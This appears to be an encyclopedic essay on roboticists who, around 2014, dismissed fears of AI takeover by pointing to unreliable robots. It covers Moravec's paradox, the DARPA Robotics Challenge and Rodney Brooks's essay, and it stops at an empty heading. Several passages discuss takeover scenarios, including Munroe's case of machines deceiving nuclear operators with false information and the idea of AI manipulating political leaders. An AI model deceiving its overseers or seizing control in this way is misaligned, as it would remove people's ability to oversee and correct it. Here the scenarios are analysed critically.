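# Roboticists' experience of fragile machines as a reason to dismiss AI takeover

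## AI takeover and the state of robotics in 2014

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. The idea is old in fiction, but it became a subject of wide public argument among scientists and business leaders in 2014. Between about 2012 and 2015, several people who had built robots argued that fears of a takeover ignored how badly real machines work. The best-known text by one of these sceptics is "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", an essay the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in November 2014.

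Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task, such as labelling images or cleaning floors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Every working system in 2014 was narrow, so people who warned of a takeover were talking about machines that nobody had built yet.

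In robotics, an actuator is any part through which a machine acts on the physical world, such as a motor, a gripper or a propeller. A robot vacuum cleaner has several (wheels, brushes, a fan), but a chess program on an office computer has no actuator that can move a piece. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The robot can look much cleverer than it is because the operator supplies the judgement.

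### The warnings of 2014

The first widely read warning of the year came in May, prompted by a Hollywood film. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in the British newspaper The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They expected the coming decades to bring advances far greater than self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri. They knew of no physical law that would stop matter from computing better than a human brain does, and they recalled the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 suggestion that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Such machines, they wrote, might outwit financial markets,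 invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons beyond human understanding. They argued that the long-term effect of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The technology site Digital Trends summarized the book as arguing that machine intelligence could eventually overtake human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth. Bostrom also described one way such a machine might take power.

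Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced his messages. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Neither message mentioned robots; the headline writer added them. Whether the fear was ever about robots became one of the main disputes between roboticists and those who had raised the alarm.

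Musk went further in October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He described AI as perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and called for an international regulatory framework (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). Hawking later told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Scientific American connected his remark with the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014 to study the dangers of the technology.

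By November the subject had reached Edge, an online magazine in which scientists write for one another and for the public. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) started from the remarks of Musk and Hawking, and Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words. Brooks and Russell both replied. Brockman did not think the subject was new, since Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had published a famous warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in 2000. He attributed the renewed interest partly to Bostrom's book.

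### What robots did for a living

Many robots were in use in 2014, but most of them did very little. Factory arms were the largest part of the industry by value. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), 220,571 industrial robots were sold in 2014, a record until 2015, and about 1.6 million were in use worldwide by the end of 2015. Car makers were the biggest customers. The American car industry had roughly one robot for every eight workers in 2015, compared with about one for every hundred in the rest of American manufacturing.

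A car plant makes the same thing many thousands of times, so it pays engineers to bring each part to the same spot in the same position and to program a robot arm to repeat one weld or one sweep of a paint gun. Much of the ingenuity is in the setup around the robot. According to *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018* (2015), from the trade site Robohub, buyers spent $10.7 billion on industrial robots in 2014 and another $21.3 billion on the integration, software, peripherals and engineering needed to make them useful.

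Robots sold outside factories were more numerous and much simpler. Robohub put 2014 sales of personal robots, notably floor cleaners, window cleaners and lawn mowers, at 4.7 million units for $2.2 billion, or less than $500 each. The best-known maker was iRobot, the Massachusetts company that Brooks had helped to found. iRobot's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2014, records sales of more than 13 million home robots over twelve years, and home robots brought in 91% of that year's revenue. The Roomba vacuum cleaner started at the push of a button or on a schedule and then worked alone. Some of the company's robots navigated only by bumping into obstacles and reacting, while others drew maps and planned a path. A floor cleaner needs few abilities, since a missed patch does little harm and the machine never has to grasp anything.

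Professional service robots were rare and expensive. Manufacturers sold 24,207 of them in 2014 for $3.77 billion, an average of about $156,000 each. Defence robots made up 45% of the units sold, mostly drones, followed by bomb-disposal and mine-clearing machines. Milking robots made up another 24%.

Bomb-disposal robots did have to climb stairs, cross rubble and handle objects that no engineer had laid out for them. iRobot had delivered more than 5,000 defence and security robots by the end of 2014, most of them to the American military for use in Iraq and Afghanistan, at prices from about $20,000 to $600,000. Soldiers teleoperated its PackBot from a safe distance, watching through the robot's cameras and steering with an operator control unit. So the robots that worked alone had either a carefully prepared workplace or a job that tolerated mistakes, and when a robot had to deal with unfamiliar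 objects in an unfamiliar place, a person usually interpreted the scene and decided what to do.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists call the pattern behind this Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks are easier for machines than the perception and movement that small children manage. Several researchers voiced it in the 1980s, but it is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

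In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how the difficulty of robotics surprised researchers. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, expecting the reasoning programs to gather information for themselves. Programs were about as good as first-year university students at pure reasoning, but even the best of them needed hours to find and pick up a few toy blocks with a camera and an arm, and often failed completely. A six-month-old baby did much better.

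Moravec drew his sharpest contrast from chess. Carnegie Mellon had recently produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the top hundred players in the world, but a person had to type in the opponent's moves. Robotics could offer only "a complex and unreliable machine" for finding and moving the actual pieces.

A chess program receives a position as an exact and complete list of which piece stands on which of 64 squares. It tries legal moves, looks some way ahead, scores the resulting positions and prints its choice in a few characters, perhaps "knight to f3". A five-year-old can make that move on a real board while thinking about something else, but a robot arm has to start with hundreds of thousands of brightness values from a camera. Its software must work out from them where the board is, which of the carved shapes is the knight and how far away it stands,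 in any lighting. The arm must then reach in without knocking over the bishop next to the knight, grip the knight firmly enough to hold it without tipping it, and release it in the middle of the right square. If the knight slips, the robot has to detect the slip and start again.

Moravec roughly estimated the difference by comparing the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, with robot vision programs, which also pick out edges and motion. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match one retina, about the power of a leading supercomputer of the day, and ten trillion to match the whole brain. By this estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving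 and moving in the real world. Scaling up from one patch of tissue to a whole brain is a large extrapolation, so the exact figures are not reliable. The ranking of the tasks is better supported, since it rests on what the machines of the time could and could not do.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at it. Nobody admires these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it, though they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. Moravec (1999) later called the result an "apparent paradox" in *Rise of the Robots* and said it had puzzled experts for years.

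The observation concerns the order in which abilities arrive, not when the harder ones will arrive, and Moravec was optimistic about the timing. In 1991 he expected computer hardware to match the human brain in less than fifty years. He tentatively forecast the first general-purpose household and factory robots for 2000 to 2010, and thought they might clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. The household part of such forecasts kept slipping. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the near-term projections in his 1988 book had held up pretty well, except that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. Several small companies had tried to sell cleaning, security and transport robots that followed prearranged paths, but customers had not wanted them. By 2014 there were millions of household robots, but they were vacuum cleaners rather than the general-purpose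 machines Moravec had forecast.

Experience of this kind taught roboticists to distrust demonstrations. Moravec listed methods that were popular in the 1980s, among them expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), fuzzy logic and neural networks, and complained that each one "produces some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems". Early successes in robotics had usually solved the easy part of a problem, even though it had looked like the hard part. Someone who had watched that happen for twenty-five years would not conclude much from a computer winning a quiz show.

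### Rodney Brooks

Few people had worked on the hard part of robotics for longer than Rodney Brooks. He was born in Australia, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, his official biography, lists him as director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then of the larger laboratory that succeeded it, from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded iRobot with two students in 1990 and was its chief technology officer for many years. In 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, which aimed to change the factory robot arm. Worth's *Rodney Brooks* explains that its robots were safe for people to work beside and that ordinary factory workers could train them for a new task without writing a program. Brooks was running Rethink's technology in 2014, and the company stayed open until 2018.

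Brooks's scientific reputation rests on a view of intelligence that he had been defending since the 1980s. Most AI researchers at the time assumed that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, and that cameras and motors could be attached later, once other people had worked out how to turn images into symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, and that typed input and output are not enough. A robot built this way needs little internal mapping or description of its surroundings because "the world is its own best model", which is always complete and up to date as long as the robot senses it often enough.

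The robot Herbert wandered around offices at MIT and removed empty soda cans from people's desks. It had no central plan, and the modules that produced its behaviour sent one another no messages. A laser system found can-shaped objects and drove the robot until its arm faced one. The arm's own routines detected when the wheels had stopped, and the arm then began to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the two fingers, the hand closed. If someone handed Herbert a can, the arm would take it away, since nothing in the system depended on how the can had got there. The design was elegant and coped well with cluttered desks, but it needed 15 separate behaviours to find and lift one soda can, which is about the same job as lifting Moravec's chess piece.

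Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. By his count, humans in roughly their present form go back 2.5 million years, and writing less than 5,000. He reasoned that moving, sensing and staying alive must be the difficult part, because evolution spent nearly all its time on them, and that language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place.

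Brooks saw that the same dates allow another reading. Perhaps symbols were the key invention, since progress was so quick once they appeared. If so, researchers could skip the long early stretch and begin with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than those built on direct contact with their surroundings. That was a fair comparison of mobile robots around 1990, but it could not settle what a system without a body might achieve. Brooks granted that his hypothesis was empirical and that further work might prove it false. He also admitted that both schools had only "vague hopes" that their successes would generalise.

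Nearly a quarter of a century later, he was still building machines to handle objects. In October 2014, the month of Musk's remarks at MIT, *Boston Magazine* ran a profile of him. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory he had once directed, shared the profile with its readers under the title *Former CSAIL director's fear*, which referred to his fear that the world would not have enough robots.

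## The argument that robots break down

Two years before that profile of Brooks, Randall Munroe argued bluntly against the idea of a machine uprising. Munroe draws the web comic xkcd, and in 2012 he had just started *What If?*, a weekly column that answers readers' absurd questions with real physics. A reader asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe said he was not an expert, but he had experience from school robotics contests, homemade underwater vehicles, an undergraduate project on robot navigation and a first job after college building robots at NASA. He had learned that robots "never, ever work right", and he concluded that the revolution would end quickly because they would break down or get stuck against walls.

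### Munroe's tour of the machines

Munroe assumed that technology stays fixed so that he could answer the question. In his scenario, every existing machine blindly attacks people, using only the abilities it already had. He granted that technology keeps improving, but thought it had a long way to go.

In a joke about a robot attack, experimental robots would leap off their laboratory benches, charge at the door, hit it and fall over. A few might have a limb that could turn a doorknob, or find the door open, but they would still have to get over the rubber strip on the threshold. Hours later, most of them would be in nearby bathrooms, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a human. The robots are bad at handling objects, walking and seeing, and any one of these weaknesses would be enough to stop the attack.

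Phones could run up credit card bills or vibrate off kitchen tables onto people's toes. Most cars would be parked, and few cars of the time could navigate without a driver, so they would mostly hit trees and telephone poles. Drivers of cars already on the road would be in more serious danger, although they could still steer through the mechanical linkage and pull the parking brake. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of around 30 miles per hour, or about 100 billion hours. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly 11 million cars moving at any moment, which Munroe rounded to ten million. He expected a heavy toll, "but not a decisive one".

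Factory arms are the biggest robots, but they are bolted to the floor, so everyone could leave. Bomb-disposal robots are mostly in storage, and he thought a couple of firefighters could subdue an armed prototype in seconds.

Munroe made two exceptions. Military drones would be dangerous, though they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars. Nuclear weapons worried him much more. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information from computers, which could feed them false information. Some of them would probably obey a false order. Munroe's one reassurance was that nuclear explosions also produce electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronic circuits, so machines that had to survive in order to rule might hold back.

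Neither exception needs a robot that can walk or open a door. A drone meets few obstacles in the air, and in the nuclear case the machines deceive people, who then do the physical work. That is closer to the manipulation of leaders that Hawking and his co-authors described in 2014 than to the *Terminator* films. Munroe's essay is therefore a good argument against an uprising of 2012 robots, but the exceptions he pointed out himself leave a large gap in it.

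His emphasis had changed by 2018. That February, the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video in which a four-legged robot with an arm opened a door and held it for another robot. Comic number 1955 appeared the next day, 14 February. According to Explain xkcd's *1955*, a page of the comic's fan-written guide, one character announces that everyone is going to die. The other thinks it would make more sense to say that the robots are going to die, given how humans react to threats. In the comic's hover text, he advises readers to be nervous about "the people with the resources to build them".

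According to Explain xkcd's *1968*, comic 1968, of 16 March, is a timeline that marks a point when AI can control unstoppable swarms of killer robots and a later point when AI rebels. Munroe labels the period between them as the part he worries about, because people would command the swarms. He was still unconvinced that AI would rebel, but his reason for worrying less about rebellion assumes that the robots will work.

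### How small failure rates add up

A formula can express the intuition behind "never, ever work right". Suppose a task has n steps, the robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the robot's chance of finishing is p^n. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task (0.99^100).

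| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Roboticists are unimpressed by videos because a robot that finishes a task 37% of the time needs only about three attempts, on average, to produce a flawless film, and the viewer sees only the good one. Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step is hardly visible in a demonstration, but by the formula, it turns a robot that usually fails a 100-step task into one that usually finishes it.

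Real tasks are easier than this if the robot can recover from mistakes. If it notices each failed step and gets one more try with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, and it will finish 100 steps 99% of the time. But a second try doesn't help if the robot has fallen downstairs and broken its arm. Using more robots also helps. If ten robots each have a 37% chance of finishing, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will. That holds only if they fail for unrelated reasons, and ten copies of one machine running the same software are quite likely to fail at the same step.

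Engineers measure wear and breakage by the mean time between failures, which is the average time a machine works before it breaks or needs help. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of working for a time t without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures and e is about 2.718. A robot with a mean time of 24 hours has a 96% chance of getting through one hour but only a 37% chance of getting through a day. Out of 1,000 such robots, about 50 would still be running after three days without repairs.

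Breakdowns matter because an AI takeover means lasting control, which requires somebody to keep power stations, factories and computers running for years. Today technicians pick up robots that fall and replace motors that burn out. In a war against humanity the technicians would be on the human side, so every breakdown would be permanent, and the machines would lose their army in days even if nobody attacked it. The argument applies even to strong, intelligent robots, but it assumes that machines would need robots to hold power, that breakdowns will stay frequent and that only people can repair robots.

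### Fukushima

The most demanding real job for robots in those years was at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. A week after the tsunami, iRobot heard that its machines might be useful there, and it donated six, knowing they would be too contaminated to come back. Brooks, who was then on the company's board, tells the story in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an essay on his website.

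The plant had no digital monitoring, so nobody knew what was happening inside the reactor buildings. Four 18-kilogram PackBots opened doors, drove in and sent back radiation readings and pictures of pipes and pressure dials. Two 157-kilogram robots moved debris, cut through fences and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner. Satoshi Tadokoro, who sent in his own robots later that year, said the shutdown would have taken considerably longer without the PackBots. When Brooks visited in April 2014, operators were still driving iRobot's machines around the buildings.

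Robots do sometimes work, even in a wrecked nuclear plant. The robots used there had benefited from almost ten years of use in Iraq and Afghanistan, and they relied on human operators, who watched the camera pictures, decided whether a robot should try to climb a pile of debris and gave it detailed instructions for each unusual door handle. The robots' software could draw maps, plan paths, turn the machine upright after a fall and retrace its route if it lost contact.

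Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* describes communication as the biggest problem for the robots at Fukushima, because the power was out and the buildings' heavy radiation shielding blocked radio signals. Some PackBots had to work in pairs, with one relaying the other's signal. A robot that depends on a person's judgement can become useless when it loses its radio link, even if nothing in it is broken.

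Brooks contrasted these plain machines with the humanoid robots that companies show on stage. He called the humanoids fake because about six people operate them out of sight and every prop has to be placed to the millimetre. He also argued that software looks much more dependable than robots because most AI programs have a human user who makes up for their mistakes, usually without noticing. A robot climbing a staircase gets no such help.

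### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Fukushima prompted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the Pentagon, to hold a contest for disaster-response robots. Gill Pratt ran it. He had led a group working on legged robots at MIT when Brooks directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory there.

The trials took place at a Florida speedway on 20 and 21 December 2013. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, including driving a utility vehicle, climbing a ladder, clearing debris from a doorway, cutting through a wall and connecting a fire hose. Teams had 30 minutes per task, according to Gizmodo's *Everything You Need to Know About Today's DARPA Robotics*. DARPA (2013) reported that the Japanese company SCHAFT won with 27 points out of 32, ahead of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) with 20. Pratt had said beforehand that he would be thrilled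 if even one team scored half the points, and four teams did.

The trials also produced the best evidence against Munroe's "never, ever". Pratt said in Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* that the hardware of the better half of the teams ran with "almost zero breakdowns". But the conditions were easy. Safety lines caught any robot that fell, and reporters compared the pace to watching paint dry. On a gusty day, the robots had trouble with a door because it swung. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie scored no points, though IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* cautioned against making much of that, since NASA had built it more or less from scratch and had little time to practise.

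DARPA made the finals much harder. They took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), a Defense Department report, lists the new conditions: all eight tasks within one hour, onboard power only, a badly degraded link to the operators, and only the better of two runs counting. The robots no longer had safety lines. DARPA (2014) had planned to forbid people from touching a robot that fell or got stuck, but teams were allowed to pick their robot up if they took a ten-minute penalty and restarted the task. According to New Atlas, the penalty represented sending in a second robot to replace the first.

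Three teams completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, a humanoid from the South Korean institute KAIST that could kneel and roll on wheels, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015). IHMC took just over 50 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took just over 55. A person would probably have needed less than ten minutes. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) complained that even the winner spent most of its time on the course doing nothing.

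Three of the 23 teams finished, or 13%. By the p^n formula, a team with about a 78% chance of succeeding at each of the eight tasks would complete all of them that often. The comparison is rough, since the teams differed widely and each had two runs, but it shows that a robot can be fairly good at every part of a job and still rarely complete it.

The public remembered the falls. DARPA, which organised the contest, wrote in *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) that "robot after robot teetered and fell". MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* reported that others grasped at thin air or walked into walls. Even CHIMP, which rolled on tracks and was widely thought unable to fall, fell in a doorway on the first day, though it still scored the maximum. An IEEE Spectrum compilation of falls had 1.4 million views within a month.

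Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon, whose joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute had entered an Atlas humanoid built by Boston Dynamics, wanted a better account than the videos gave. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own reports of what had gone wrong. Many of the causes were tiny. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Software bugs that months of testing on replica courses had missed appeared during the contest. The paper points out that even drunk people hold on to something, but no robot used the stair rail.

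Atkeson and colleagues' own Atlas had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days". They could not repair it themselves, so they often ran it with broken parts. They had planned to drill with two hands, which was more reliable when both worked, but this turned out to be a big mistake because its two electric forearms were rarely both working at once. Most of the humanoids fell during the contest, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the teams that attempted everything, only CHIMP and their own robot would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, if no one could have gone in to rescue them. None of the robots could have coped with the real Fukushima, and they wrote that "there is something wrong with robotics".

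The paper gives the hardware argument less support on what caused the failures. Its authors entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, and came out believing that the operators were. The top six teams all made serious operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. No robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. Typically an operator marked an object, such as a valve, in the camera picture, and the robot then worked out the object's exact position and size, planned its own steps and kept its balance. The robots also owed their successes to the operators, and would probably have completed very few tasks without them.

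Before the finals, Markoff (2015) had already used the contest in the New York Times to answer Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, he called it a reality check and wrote that nobody needed to worry about a Terminator "creating havoc anytime soon". Pratt told the newspaper: "Without the person, these machines could hardly do anything at all." The article also gives a reason to be cautious about such verdicts. In DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, no entrant got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course. A Stanford vehicle won the next race a year later. Driving on an open road is a much easier problem than the one in Pomona, as the leader of the Stanford team said, but Atkeson and colleagues also expected dramatic improvement if DARPA repeated the robotics contest.

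### Pratt, Winfield and Rus

Pratt, who had watched more robots fall over than almost anyone, did not fear an uprising. In August 2015, as he was about to leave DARPA, he gave Defense One an interview, published as *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015). He said machines like those in the contest were "many, many years off" from real use because they first had to become cheaper, more effective and more reliable. They also had very little physical strength. To this point his argument is the same as Munroe's, though Pratt had better data to support it.

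Elsewhere in the interview, Pratt raised a different concern. "The danger is not in the legs," he said. "It's in the camera and the microphone." He was thinking of stolen data and malicious software, which threaten phones and laptops as much as robots. If robots share what they learn over a network, they can all learn a new way of grasping an object at once, but malicious software can spread to all of them too. Pratt also expected robots to improve. He compared their new ability to see with the evolution of eyes, which some biologists think set off the rapid spread of animal forms about 540 million years ago. He could not say when robotics would reach a tipping point, but thought that when it did, "it will be fast because it will build on itself". That view is inconsistent with treating the robots' falls in 2015 as lasting protection.

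Alan Winfield, a British roboticist who works on robot ethics, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) a small robot that predicted the consequences of its actions and tried to stop another robot, standing in for a human, from driving into a hole. It succeeded every time. With two robots to save, it rescued one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14, although it always had time to save one. Nothing had broken, but the robot kept switching between the two it was trying to help.

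Winfield argued against fear of an AI takeover in The Observer on 10 August 2014 without mentioning breakdowns. He listed what would have to happen: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. He called this "a sequence of big ifs" and concluded: "The risk, while not impossible, is improbable." He wrote mostly about the first step. Existing systems were all narrow, and he thought the gap between them and general intelligence was as wide as the gap between current spaceflight and faster-than-light travel.

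This applies the same p^n argument to the disaster instead of the robot. Winfield gave no figures, but five steps with even odds would give a probability of about 3%. The result depends heavily on the odds, and the steps are not independent, since an AI that understood its own workings would be more likely to succeed in improving them. Many people would also see a 3% chance of losing control of the future as a reason to act. Winfield did not really disagree. Bostrom had complained that hardly anyone was working on how to control a superintelligence, and Winfield wrote that he agreed "100%" and was one of the few who were. He objected to obsessive worry that drew attention away from climate change, bioterrorism and the AI systems already in use.

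Daniela Rus, who then headed CSAIL, the MIT laboratory that Brooks had once led, took a similar position in her *Remarks about AI* of 30 September 2017. She said AI was "just a tool" and that she did not believe machines would take over the world. Her reason was that nobody really knew how to turn narrow systems into general ones, so experts generally thought the problem was decades away. She also expected robots to struggle with unpredictable movement and fine motor skills, but she applied this point to jobs rather than to AI takeover. Robots might take over welding and packaging, she thought, but would be of limited use in construction or forestry. To address the fear of AI takeover, she proposed agreeing on concrete benchmarks for when to start worrying. This would work only if the danger approached slowly enough for someone to notice and "hit the brakes". Rus thought it would, whereas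 Pratt, two years earlier, had expected the change in robotics to be fast when it came.

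## Rodney Brooks's 2014 essay

Three years before Rus called AI "just a tool", Brooks called it a tool in the title of an essay. He posted the essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics, on 10 November 2014, and Robohub republished it in full the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He was responding to a run of press articles about malevolent AI, and to warnings from prominent people who worked in technology but not in AI. He advised readers to "relax. Chill." He pointed out that the fear was old. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *I, Robot* (2004), a computer decides that people are unfit to run things and starts killing them.

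Brooks's main claim was that nobody should worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought the worry came from seeing real advances in one part of AI and overlooking how much more a machine would need before it had intentions and goals of its own. He called such a machine volitional AI and thought it was very far off, whether benevolent or malevolent.

### What deep learning did and did not supply

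The advances were in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on many examples. Brooks wrote that it could teach a machine to classify inputs or fit a curve to measurements. A machine could then detect whether a picture contained a cat, or use rising temperature readings from a sensor to predict that part of a jet engine was about to fail.

In both cases he put the word "know" in quotation marks. A network might form a category that matched the cats in a set of videos without understanding how cats differ from dogs, or that cats and dogs are much more like each other than like salamanders. It could not explain how it reached an answer, work out what followed from the answer, tell when the answer applied, or consider what would be different if the answer were false. It also had no desires. Brooks held that a malevolent AI would need all of these capacities and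 more, including an understanding of human goals and motives.

That was a fair description of the image classifiers of the day, but some of the missing abilities matter more for danger than others. A fox can hunt hens without being able to explain how it knows where they are. The ability to consider what would happen if things were different matters much more, because planning means comparing possible actions by their results. Chess programs had been doing that for decades, though only within the rules of chess.

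### The Roomba and Baxter

Brooks took his examples from the two companies he had helped to found. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, since most others repeated fixed motions or had an operator. It finds its way around after someone moves the furniture, and it senses obstacles before touching them, slows down and turns away. An acoustic sensor in its suction system detects dirt banging around in the airflow, and the robot circles over that spot until the noise drops below a set level.

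The Roomba does not know that people exist. It treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognise people as a special kind of thing and have some expectations about them. It also doesn't know that houses exist, that its real job is to clean them for people, or that people have anything to do with the dirt.

Brooks considered Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, a little less intentional than the Roomba, but more dexterous and more aware of people. It had a little common sense. If it dropped a part on the way to a box, it abandoned the movement because it had nothing left to put down. It used the forces expected in its arms to seat parts in fixtures, and it stopped and backed off when it bumped into someone. But it did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

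Brooks meant this as reassurance, and it is reassuring about a vacuum cleaner. But the same failure to distinguish people from furniture would be alarming in a much more capable machine.

### Symbol grounding

An obvious suggestion was to connect a robot to a system that knew more about the world, such as IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning computer, Watson. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to do this with a Roomba or a Baxter, because the technical difficulties were enormous and poorly understood and the benefits were unknown.

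The symbol grounding problem is the difficulty of linking a machine's words and symbols to the things they stand for. A program can collect any number of sentences about cups, but a robot has to link the word "cup" to a patch of brightness values from its camera, a shape its fingers can close around, and the chance that the cup is full of hot coffee. Researchers had known about the problem for decades but had made little progress. Some were working on "cloud robotics", in which many robots pool what they learn. Brooks thought this was good work that gave learning programs more data, but did not think it led directly to the other parts of intelligence.

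Two projects had tried to write down common sense. Doug Lenat and his team had spent twenty years, by Brooks's count, on Cyc, a collection of millions of carefully written logical sentences describing what everyone learns in childhood. Pushpinder Singh at MIT tried to collect such knowledge faster through a public website, Open Mind Common Sense, where people typed simple English statements or sorted the shapes of objects. His software extracted millions of relationships from their contributions. Brooks called Cyc heroic and said both collections had helped many research projects. But Cyc had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world, and researchers were still struggling to make a major advance with either collection.

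This is good evidence that nobody can give a machine common sense by writing it out sentence by sentence, but weaker evidence that every other method would take centuries. Brooks also attributed the slow progress to limited demand for a solution. A problem that few people have a reason to work on can stay unsolved for a long time without being especially hard.

### A century to land on a branch

Brooks used aviation to explain why progress takes so long. People had been flying winged machines for well over a hundred years, but only very recently had researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT got one to land on a branch, which a bird does somewhere in the world at least once every microsecond. To stop so abruptly, a wing has to tilt up until it stalls. Air then no longer flows smoothly over it, and the usual equations of flight no longer apply. Tedrake and others had to work out the mathematics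 of stalled flight. Faster computers gave them better tools, but "pouring more computation onto flying" did not solve the problem.

Brooks was arguing against the belief that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years, would produce intelligence by itself. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) had already considered four explanations for why robots and simulated creatures were less lifelike than animals. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their test environments might be too simple, they might lack computing power, or they might be missing an idea. He favored the last explanation and called the missing idea "the juice", which he thought was probably some new mathematics.

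The book also contains some evidence for the other side. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not very different from a program of the mid-1960s, but it looked at 200 million positions per second rather than a few hundred. Kasparov was surprised that it could play "as though it had a plan". Brooks accepted that computing power alone had produced what felt like a new kind of ability, but he doubted that it would be enough for intelligence in general.

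The comparison with aviation can also count against Brooks. Aeroplanes outdid birds in speed, range and load, carried passengers across oceans and destroyed cities long before anyone could make one perch. The difficulty of copying an animal's ability is therefore weak evidence about how soon a machine will have large effects.

Finally, Brooks questioned whether a brain is a computer at all. In the 1930s Alan Turing based his model of computation on people who did calculations by hand, and in the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based theirs on neurons. Since then, Brooks wrote, the comparison had reversed, and people used the computer as a metaphor for the brain. In 2002 he had recalled a children's book that compared the brain to a telephone switching network, and he would not have been surprised if a new one compared it to the World Wide Web. He wanted to see someone simulate a simple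 worm's brain, with all the worm's behaviours, before he would believe in simulating the human cortex. That is a sensible demand of people who hope to build AI by copying a brain, but it does not apply to other methods.

### The three requirements

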